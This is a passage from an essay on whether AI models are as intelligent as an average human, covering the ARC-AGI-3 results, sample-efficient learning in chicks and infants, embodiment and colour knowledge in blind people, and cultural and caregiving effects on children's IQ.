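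When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, it wrote the grids as numbers and never said in the prompt which number stood for which colour. The model used the correct colours anyway, which suggests that it had trained on plenty of ARC material. ARC Prize believes that models have also benefited from developers repeatedly having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions. There is no similar evidence about Astra and ARC-AGI-3, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't published the training data.

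People also bring more than Core Knowledge to these games. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, keys and other objects in a simple platform game, so that players could no longer use prior knowledge to guess what they were for. The time people needed rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. ARC Prize's participants had no recognisable keys, but most adults in San Francisco know that a game has levels and that clicking on something may change it.

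Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar game from very little contact with it, which is a real achievement if intelligence means the ability to learn. But whether Astra learns more efficiently than a person, in Chollet's sense, depends on how much relevant knowledge and experience each already had, and nobody has measured that.

### Giving animals and machines the same surroundings

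Another approach is to control experience from the start. Researchers can't do this with human babies, but Justin Wood of Indiana University has done it with newborn chicks. In an experiment published in 2013, each chick spent its first week in a chamber where the only object it could see was a virtual one, turning through a limited range of angles on a screen. In the second week, it saw that object from new angles alongside an unfamiliar one. Chicks stay close to whatever they have imprinted on, and these chicks generally recognised their object from the new angles.

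Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a virtual copy of the chamber for *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) and recorded what a simulated chick would see while moving around in it. They trained vision networks on these images alone. The networks learned without labels, by treating images close together in time as views of the same thing. They could then distinguish the objects from new angles, as the chicks had. This is good evidence that such networks don't always need vastly more visual data than a newborn animal.

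But the researchers contributed to the networks' performance. To read out what a network had learned, they trained a simple classifier on labelled images, whereas the chicks received no labels. They also gave the networks the rule about images close in time, which served as a prior. The chicks had priors of their own, including the urge to follow the first thing they saw.

Denizhan Pak and colleagues from the same group set a harder task in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for View-Invariant Object Recognition* (2023). They put artificial agents in the virtual chamber, let them move around and rewarded them for curiosity. Some agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with, much like imprinted chicks. But they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, while nearly all the chicks recognised it from new ones. So the images contained enough information for a network to learn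 from, but the agents didn't learn to use it as the chicks did.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

The nearest equivalent for human children comes from Sam, an Australian boy who wore a head-mounted camera for a couple of hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1 per cent of his waking hours in that period. They paired still frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances and trained a network to match each utterance with what Sam was seeing at the time.

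Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from Sam's recordings. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time across 22 words, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A network from OpenAI that had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web did only about five points better. But the accuracy of Vong and colleagues' network fell to 35 per cent on pictures of single objects that weren't from Sam's home.

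The study shows that a network can connect some words with things using a small fraction of one child's experience and no built-in knowledge of language. Earlier theories of word learning often assumed that children need special rules, such as expecting a new word to name a whole object. However, the network learned only a small set of mostly concrete nouns and did poorly with unfamiliar pictures, whereas a two-year-old who knows "ball" can usually recognise one in a shop. The network also learned from speech that people had already transcribed, while Sam had to pick out words from a stream of sound.

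In some respects, the network had less to learn from than Sam did, because it received still frames and couldn't reach for a ball or follow somebody's gaze. In a follow-up, *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), Xueyi Ke and colleagues found units inside the same network that responded to kinds of objects whose names were not in its vocabulary, and used these units to recognise the objects. The network had apparently learned to recognise more kinds of objects than it could name, as babies do, so the original word test had understated what it learned from Sam's recordings.

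These studies weaken the claim that artificial networks can learn only from enormous amounts of data. But none of them produced a network with anything like a child's general abilities, and the models that people compare with an average adult are still trained on enormous datasets.

### Children who learn better than adults

If intelligence is efficiency of learning, some children may be more intelligent than their parents. *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition* (Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker, 2018) estimated from a grammar quiz taken by about 670,000 English speakers that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about 17 and then declines. In a 2014 experiment, Christopher Lucas and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds and adults a machine that lit up only when certain objects were placed on it together. The children were better at learning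 this unusual rule, apparently because the adults kept expecting a single object to light it up.

Chollet's formula gives a lower score the more experience someone needed to acquire a skill, even if most people would take that skill as a sign of intelligence. A nurse may recognise a dangerous infection within minutes because she has seen hundreds of cases. A student who reached the same level after fewer cases would score higher than she would.

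A defender of the definition can reply that the score is an average over many tasks. A five-year-old can't learn accountancy to any useful standard, however long she is taught, so she gets no credit for it, while an adult who learns it does. The adult therefore probably scores higher on a list of adult tasks. But the ranking then depends on which tasks we include and how we value them, which is a problem for any measure that gives a single score.

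Psychologists have long distinguished **fluid intelligence**, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from **crystallised intelligence**, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Chollet's definition is mainly about fluid intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. This seems the better view, because people who call someone as intelligent as an average adult usually mean that she can learn new things and has already learned a good deal.

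### Learning that lasts

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, copy another child or follow an adult's instructions, and she switches between these methods by herself. For a model, engineers collect the data, choose the training method and decide when to use it. If the world changes, they have to train the model again. Dupoux and colleagues say learning has been "outsourced" to these engineers and propose a system that would decide for itself when to observe and when to act.

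Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the program it produces. With a game-playing network, for example, the training process is the learning system and the finished network is the program. In his view, only the learning system has intelligence. If a chatbot's weights stay fixed, then the intelligence belongs to the process that trained it, perhaps including the engineers.

Models now learn a great deal within a task. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra started without instructions, worked out the rules and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own. In one note, it planned to extend one coloured mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first. Nobody retrained it between the first level and the last. If learning means doing better because of what has happened so far, Astra learned, so "essentially nothing" is too strong a description of how much current models learn.

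It doesn't follow that Astra learns as a person does. Astra keeps what it works out about a game only in its notes and preserved reasoning, so if someone deletes these, it starts the next attempt from the beginning. A person who has played ten such games is usually quicker at the eleventh, even if she has forgotten the details of the earlier ones.

Human memory disorders show that a person can lose most of one of these kinds of learning and keep another. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts or events. Two years later he had an IQ of 112, and he could follow a conversation and solve problems. So a person can have above-average scores with very little lasting learning of this kind. But Molaison had 27 years of ordinary learning behind him, and he needed other people to look after him for the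 rest of his life. He could also still learn some skills. He got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, though he couldn't remember having practised.

Researchers could compare lasting learning in people and models by adapting the later-session test that Richardson and colleagues suggest. People and models would play one game on Monday and a related one on Friday. The model could keep any notes it had chosen to write, and the score would be the number of actions saved in the second game by having played the first. The first attempts that ARC Prize recorded can't provide the human scores, because they don't show whether people still remembered on Friday what they had learned on Monday.

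## Whether intelligence needs a body

Henry Molaison could learn to trace a star in a mirror because he had a hand to draw with and eyes to watch it. A chatbot has no hands or eyes, and some philosophers and psychologists think this limits its intelligence even in subjects like mathematics, where a body seems to matter little. They give different reasons, and the evidence bears on each differently.

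### Three theses about the body

The constitutive thesis is that a body is part of what intelligence is. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people understand everyday things more through bodily skills than through facts. We know a chair as something to sit on, and chairs would be useless for this if our knees bent backwards. A program might store thousands of facts about chairs and still lack the skill that lets a tired walker see a low wall as a seat. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), arguing that thinking consists in a creature's active dealings with its surroundings, a view now known as **enactivism**.

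Other researchers make the causal claim that intelligence develops only in something that acts with a body. In a classic experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) studied ten pairs of kittens that had lived in the dark. For a few hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum, pulling the other along in a small gondola. Both saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten's own steps changed what it saw. Later the walking kittens put out their paws to meet an approaching surface and avoided a steep drop, but the carried kittens did neither.

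In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), Linda Smith and Michael Gasser used research on babies to argue that intelligence emerges as a creature senses and acts. They advised engineers to build machines that explore physically. A baby who bangs a cup on a tray sees, hears and feels the blow at once, so what she learns through one sense can help her interpret the others.

The kitten experiment shows that acting matters for guiding movement by sight, a much narrower ability than intelligence in general. The carried kittens also caught up after about two days of running free in a lighted room, so they can't have been missing much.

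A third thesis is that some words must get their meaning from the senses. Stevan Harnad argued for it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unknown words. He concluded that not all words need this direct link to the senses, since a child who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

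Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this to language models in 2020. In their story, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts replying as one of them. This works for small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

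A current chatbot would probably give sensible advice about the bear, because people have written a great deal about bear attacks. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice means something only to the person who reads it. But their argument covered only systems that learn from the form of language alone, and they accepted that other kinds of data could change the conclusion. Current models don't train on text alone, so the octopus represents them poorly.

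### Colour without sight

Experiments by Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University suggest that people born blind can understand colour, though they may not learn the colours of particular things. This is nearly the opposite of John Locke's view that a person born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow but could never understand colour. Bedny, a neuroscientist, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that Locke's intuition is still common.

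Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of real and invented objects (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar inferences about the invented objects. Locke thought blind people could learn arbitrary facts about colour, but the blind participants knew fewer of these facts than the sighted participants did, and understood more about colour than he thought they could.

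An earlier study from the same group, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), compared what blind and sighted people know about how animals look. Participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. According to AOP's *Elephant or hippo* (2019), both groups thought that dolphins are shaped like sharks and that sloths have a texture like a grizzly bear's. The groups disagreed most about colour, the feature that sighted people find easiest to put into words. The blind participants seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. If they had simply been remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best.

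These inferences have limits. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted participants both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants thought bears were larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which participants had to convey words through silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up.

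In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. On average, a sighted person's answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

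Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects whose colours serve a purpose. Blind participants explained their answers about the fairy-tale book by saying, for example, that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 justified its answer about manuals by citing the ones it had "seen", so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers. When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.6 with those of the blind participants but at only 0.23 with those of the sighted participants. With 30 pairs, a correlation of 0.23 could easily be chance.

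The results for blind people are evidence against the narrow idea that a word for something visible gets its meaning only through sight. These results are compatible with Harnad's view, because blind people can build on words they have learned through touch, hearing and smell. They know from handling fruit that bananas are much alike, and from riding in cars that cars differ. GPT-4 had no such experience, but its answers were still fairly close to the human ones.

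### Hands, legs and touch

When we watch someone throw a ball, our brains activate some of the same plans we would use to throw it ourselves. Some psychologists concluded that we understand other people's actions by silently imitating them. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this on a small group of people born with no arms or very short ones, who had no arm movements of their own to use for such imitation. In eight experiments, these people generally recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as well as other participants.

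When the same researchers later reduced the moving figures to a few points of light, making the task harder, people born without arms were worse at recognising arm actions than leg actions. Having the limb apparently helps when there is little to see, but ordinary recognition doesn't depend on it.

A child who has never crawled or walked is a closer human parallel to the kitten in the gondola. James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer tested toddlers with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, and reported in 2002 that these toddlers searched for hidden objects as successfully as other children. Their parents carried them around, and most could use their hands a little. Still, they should have done much worse if children had to move on their own to understand where things are.

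Deafblind people learn with the fewest senses. In the 1970s, Soviet officials announced that four deafblind students from a boarding school in Zagorsk, near Moscow, had earned psychology degrees at Moscow State University. *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, by Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, describes the claim that the four had been completely deaf and blind from birth, with no language or conscious thought until their teachers gave them both. The school's supporters took this as proof of the Marxist doctrine that society forms the whole personality and genes play no part.

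Efimov and colleagues call the claims a falsification. They say that all four students lost their sight and hearing only after learning to speak, and that two could still hear a little while the other two could see well enough to take public transport alone. One of them, David Dubrovsky, was a leading critic of the experiment at the time, so this is one side's account of a bitter dispute. If it is right, Zagorsk shows what good teachers can do for people who already have some language, but not that a mind can come from teaching alone.

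Blaise Agüera y Arcas has cited deafblind learners, including Turing's example of Helen Keller, as evidence that language can make up for missing senses. But even in the official version of the Zagorsk story, the students had bodies and could touch, smell, taste and walk around. Efimov and colleagues add that deafblind children reach language through practical skills and gestures, and keep using gestures afterwards.

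These cases make it unlikely that any one sense or limb is necessary for intelligence, but they don't show that people could be intelligent without any of them. Unlike a chatbot, everyone in these studies felt hunger and pain, knew by touch where their own body ended, and could make things happen by moving.

### An alien on the radio

Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who argue that language models already have general intelligence, conclude that motor abilities are separate from it and that the demand for a body is a human-centred bias which people apply only to AI. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they say that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for decades communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser without becoming any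 less intelligent.

Hawking is a weak example of intelligence without a body. He was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, and had already learned to walk, played with other children and taken a degree at Oxford. Even in his last years he could see, hear and feel. His life shows that a person can keep a brilliant mind after losing nearly all movement, but not whether anyone could develop such a mind without ever having had a body.

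The alien is a better example, because it has no ordinary childhood to explain its intelligence. If it discussed physics with us for years and corrected our mistakes, it would seem unreasonable not to call it intelligent until we knew whether it had a body. This is a good argument against the constitutive thesis, at least as a claim about the ordinary meaning of the word "intelligent", but it doesn't count against the causal thesis. Imagining a disembodied alien doesn't tell us how to produce one, just as imagining a person who speaks perfect French without having learned it doesn't tell us how to produce such a person.

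In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner doubts that any serious expert thinks intelligence requires a human body. He notes that many who think it requires a body of some kind are happy to call some molluscs intelligent, so the charge of human-centred bias does not apply to them. He says they think general intelligence requires getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. He also suspects Chen and colleagues of conflating "intelligent", which the alien clearly is, with "generally intelligent", which it may not be. Conner describes himself as a novice, but these are fair points.

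Dreyfus comes closer to requiring a human body than Conner acknowledges. If we understand chairs through the way our own knees bend, a machine would need something like our knees to share that understanding. That may be a reasonable condition for having a humanlike mind, and so for the kind reading of the phrase, but it would be an odd one for intelligence in general.

If intelligence requires only feedback, software can provide it. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, and Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by seeing what its moves did. Pothos and Widdows want a concept of general intelligence that isn't tied to any particular sort of body, but they still require having a body and knowing that one has it. They reason that a body creates needs, which drive behaviour, and lets a creature check its beliefs against the world. A coding agent can check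 its beliefs about a program by running it, but it has no bodily needs, such as hunger, to drive its behaviour.

Another commenter on Daily Nous, Daniel Story, finds a tension between this argument and Chen and colleagues' definition, which covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the radio alien can't do one of the main ones. Chen and colleagues could answer that the word "almost" leaves room for this, or that moving isn't cognitive. Either answer is defensible, but it depends on a decision about which tasks count, and the alien example doesn't settle that.

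### What models know about touch and movement

Studying language models can at least show how much someone could learn about bodily experience without having any. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales and compared the results with ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales measure qualities that aren't tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how much people experience what the word names through sight, touch, hearing, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. Five measure how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or the mouth.

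People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. They counted the scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

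All four models did best on the general scales and worse on the bodily ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe their movements in writing, or that concepts of movement may depend more on experience than other concepts do. The first explanation would mean that the text has a gap, which better data could fill. The second would support the critics of disembodied AI.

The researchers classed GPT-4 and Gemini as models trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales that are closely linked to vision in people's ratings, including touch and how easy a thing is to picture. How closely a scale was linked to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, compared with about 26 per cent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Images probably helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't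 published enough about its training to separate their effects. If GPT-4 did train on images, the model in Hauptman and colleagues' colour study may not have learned from language alone either, even though it was tested only with text.

The ratings date mostly from 2023. The researchers first asked how much the models experienced a word through the senses, but got the reply that the models had no body, so they asked about human beings instead. The answers therefore measure knowledge about human experience. A sighted person might do badly at the same task if she had to answer on behalf of people born blind.

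Models can acquire much of this knowledge without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of English words. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on movement.

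But the improvement depended on the form of the task. Extra training on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved the model's ratings. Wu and colleagues also had to start from human ratings, so their model learned about bodily experience secondhand.

Newer models still differ from people when nobody tells them which features to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by giving them abstract words such as "justice" and asking for the properties or situations that came to mind. People often mention feelings, but the models did so less and gave more words that are merely associated with the given word. For each word, the researchers compared how often models and people gave each type of answer. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the estimated correlation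 between two groups of people was 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

When models were asked to rate words directly for qualities such as emotion, colour or movement, the best reached a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better on this task. So the models contain a good deal of information about which words people connect with feelings and sensations, but their free answers don't reflect it as people's do. The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 also overstates the difference, because the 0.97 comes from comparing the averages of two groups, and one person's answers would agree with a group's much less closely. The people in that experiment also spoke German, while the models worked with English translations.

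All these studies measure how closely systems resemble people. A system could describe justice in an unusual way and still reason well about a court case, so the results count mainly against the kind reading. Researchers have to give a system physical problems to find out whether lacking a body makes it less able.

### Watching and handling things

In 2025 researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, a set of short videos that test expectations about objects. Some show possible events and others show impossible ones, such as an object that disappears while hidden behind a screen. People could tell them apart almost perfectly, but most of the models tested did no better than guessing. Current models may well do better, but the result shows that a system could answer physics exam questions while lacking expectations that babies have in their first year.

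Another Meta system from the same year, V-JEPA 2, learned by predicting what happens next in more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In laboratories where it had never trained, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. The carried kittens were similar, in that they had watched for weeks and needed only two days of acting to catch up. This is evidence against the strong causal thesis that a machine has to learn about objects mainly by handling them. But moving an object across a table is a very simple skill, and the system did need some recordings of a robot in action.

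Housework is much harder. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 set 50 household tasks for a simulated robot with two arms, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The winning entry scored 26 per cent. Poor hardware can't explain this, because people operating the same simulated robot by remote control had given the organisers 10,000 successful demonstrations. Those people had years of experience with cupboards and dishes, and could also plan. The score doesn't show which of these the winning system lacked. Robot control is improving quickly, so the score may soon be out of date.

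### Whether to count bodily skills

Psychologists usually try to keep physical skill out of an intelligence score. In one part of the Wechsler test, people arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. If a man's hands shake, a good examiner will skip that part or test him another way rather than conclude that he can't see how the blocks fit together. By this tradition, lacking hands makes a machine harder to test but no less intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues follow it by leaving the control of movement out of their definition of AGI.

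Pothos and Widdows argue for including bodily skills. They say schools and universities have long treated writing as intelligence and skill with the hands as something lesser, and that this habit now favours chatbots. They would judge a task by its complexity, whether it involves writing or manual work. Fitting a kitchen in a crooked old house takes as much planning as many office jobs. Efimov and colleagues go further and define AGI as a robot that can learn and act in both physical and virtual surroundings, with and without words. No chatbot could meet that definition, however much it knew, and Stephen Hawking would have failed the physical part because of his paralysis.

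The best solution is to test judgment about physical things separately from control of a body. If a pipe bursts under a sink, a system that sees the leak through a phone camera can say which valve to turn and what will happen if the valve is stuck. An average adult can usually work this out, even with both arms in plaster. Any test that claims to cover average human intelligence should include such judgment, and a system that lacks it should lose marks however well it writes.

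When researchers compare people and machines at physical tasks, such as turning the valve, both should operate the same robot, as the people in the BEHAVIOR demonstrations did. A person using her own hands would have a far better body than the machine, so the result would partly measure the quality of the robot's fingers.

On the task reading, the choice of tasks can decide whether a system counts as being as intelligent as an average human. If the tasks include cooking, cleaning and looking after a toddler, a system that can't control a robot is plainly below average, however well it does in mathematics. If they include only what a person could do by phone or computer, the same system may well match the average person. Anyone who uses the shorter list should say that their claim covers only work done by phone or computer, because many people spend most of their working day on work that can't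 be done that way.

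## Whether intelligence needs growing up among people

An adult who knows which valve to turn when a pipe bursts probably learned it from a parent, a neighbour or a video. Hardly anyone works out counting, cooking or map reading on their own, either. Some psychologists and anthropologists think most of what we call human intelligence comes from other people in this way. If so, a chatbot's lack of parents and teachers may matter more than its lack of hands.

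### The cultural account

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, argued that children first think with other people and only later alone. For example, a girl who has lost her shoe finds it because her father asks where she last wore it, and a year later she asks herself the same question. Vygotsky therefore thought that testing children alone missed what they could do with help. He described two children with a mental age of eight. With hints and leading questions from an adult, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other got no further than problems for nine-year-olds.

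Michael Tomasello, who has compared children and apes for decades, attributes much of the difference between them to shared intentionality, the ability and desire to share goals, plans and experiences. Two children carrying a table know they are doing it together, so each adjusts when the other stumbles. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* notes that Tomasello calls this idea "Neo-Vygotskyian". It also objects that the benefits of cooperation today can't explain why a desire to cooperate evolved in our ancestors but not in those of chimpanzees.

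The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), illustrates the cultural account with stories of lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper's Creek in Australia and lived largely on a fern called nardoo. The local Yandruwandha people also ate nardoo, but they prepared it in a way that removed most of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers apparently copied only part of the method, and they weakened and died even though they were eating their fill. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The Yandruwandha didn't need to know why their method worked, since each generation could learn it from the one before.

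### Apes and two-year-olds

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested a prediction of this account. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, children too young for school should be about as good as apes with objects and much better with people. The children should do better at everything if humans are instead more intelligent than apes in general. The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

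| Kind of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent on the three physical scales, but on the three social scales the children averaged 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* mentions a similar result for bonobos.

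A large part of the social gap comes from one task with only three trials, in which an experimenter showed how to solve a problem that wasn't obvious. Without that task, the children would average about 68 per cent and the chimpanzees about 48, a gap of 20 points instead of 38. The two groups had equal physical scores overall but differed widely on individual tasks. When the task was to pull in a reward with a stick, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23 per cent of the children did. The children were better at inferring where a reward was from the noise it made or the shape it gave to a cover. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

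Humans also designed and administered the tests, and each child had a parent in the room. Boesch and Leavens criticised this sort of unequal condition. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that having a human partner disadvantaged apes. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't show how apes would have done after two years in a German family. The children had already been talking for about a year, so some of their social skill may have come from their upbringing.

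### A brain or a brain plus a culture

If a two-year-old handles objects about as well as a chimpanzee, most of the large difference between adults of the two species must develop later. Herrmann and colleagues think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. An average adult's score therefore measures both the brain and what a particular society has taught it.

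In the early 1930s Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria told farmers in Uzbekistan that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Some who had never been to school said they couldn't say because they hadn't been there. Refusing to vouch for what you haven't seen is sensible, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. *Understanding others' preferences* lists visual perception, memory for places, number skills and ways of learning from others among the abilities that vary across societies.

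Nobody can remove the effects of culture from a person's intelligence and then compare what is left with a machine. A newborn and an untrained network would both score zero on a reasoning test. The "average human" in "as intelligent as an average human" therefore has to be someone with an upbringing, and the natural comparison is with a model trained on human writing.

### When care is missing

Studies of severely deprived children can show how much a human mind depends on upbringing. In 2001 American researchers began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project with 136 young children from Romania's state institutions. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) describes many such institutions as having too few carers, who seldom responded to individual children, and making all the children eat, sleep and use the toilet at the same times.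 The researchers drew numbers from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families recruited by the project and which would stay. They also followed children born in the same maternity hospitals who lived with their own parents. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports the results at age 18.

| Group | Average IQ at four and a half | Average IQ at 18 |
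|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in an institution | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Assigned to a foster family | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 109.3 | 94.8 |

The researchers used different tests at the two ages, so the lower scores at 18 don't mean that the children had lost ability. The researchers chose at random which children went to foster families, so the difference of about nine points between the top two groups is good evidence that family care raises IQ. That difference probably understates the benefit, because only 20 of the 68 children assigned to stay in an institution were still in one by the age of four and a half, and the researchers kept counting the others in their original group.

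The much larger gap between these children and those who had always lived with their parents is harder to interpret, because the abandoned children weighed nearly 600 grams less at birth, on average. Some of the harm may have come before they entered an institution.

Children who joined a foster family before they were 18 months old had an average IQ of 85 at four and a half, compared with 72 for those who joined after 30 months, although the late group had only eight children. The IQ advantage of early placement had disappeared at ages 8 and 12. At 18, each month of delay was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower, but this result was only borderline significant. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, distinguish a **critical period**, after which a missing experience does permanent harm, from a **sensitive period**, after which recovery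 is difficult but possible. The pattern in the IQ scores looks more like a sensitive period than a critical one.

### Care, food and language

Moving to a foster family changes a child's food, home and school as well as the people who look after her. Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of early caregiving could account for 49 per cent of the effect on IQ at 18, and the security of the child's attachment to a caregiver for 71 per cent. The two overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100. Height and weight didn't explain the effect. In Ian Sample's *A loving family can boost children*, the researchers say that better food probably doesn't explain it either, because the children had adequate meals before they moved.

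But *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* warns that a child can catch up in height without recovering in other ways, so growth measurements can't rule out an effect of diet. Humphreys and colleagues don't rule one out either.

A trial in Jamaica in the 1980s separated the effects of food and attention more directly. Sally Grantham-McGregor and colleagues divided 129 unusually short toddlers into four groups. One received a milk-based supplement for two years, one had weekly visits from a health worker who showed the mother how to play with her child, one had both, and one had neither. Food and play each helped the children's development at first, but when the researchers tested them again at 17 and 18, only those who had received the play visits still had higher IQs.

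Deaf people in Nicaragua show what can happen when children grow up with family care but without language. Nicaragua had no sign language of its own until the late 1970s, when deaf children came together at a school in Managua and began to create one. Younger pupils then made it richer. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adolescent and adult signers for two years, using a false-belief task that needed very few words. Adults who grew up with the earliest form of the language had few signs for mental states and failed the task, which hearing children normally pass when young. Signers whose language developed during the study also came to understand false beliefs.

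Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a language and communicated with their own gestures. The adults could tell what a person across the table saw and how it looked from there, but they failed false-belief tasks. They had families, friends and ordinary social lives, so a lack of company doesn't explain the failure. Hearing adults with almost no schooling did better, though not all passed, which suggests that a lack of schooling isn't the whole explanation.

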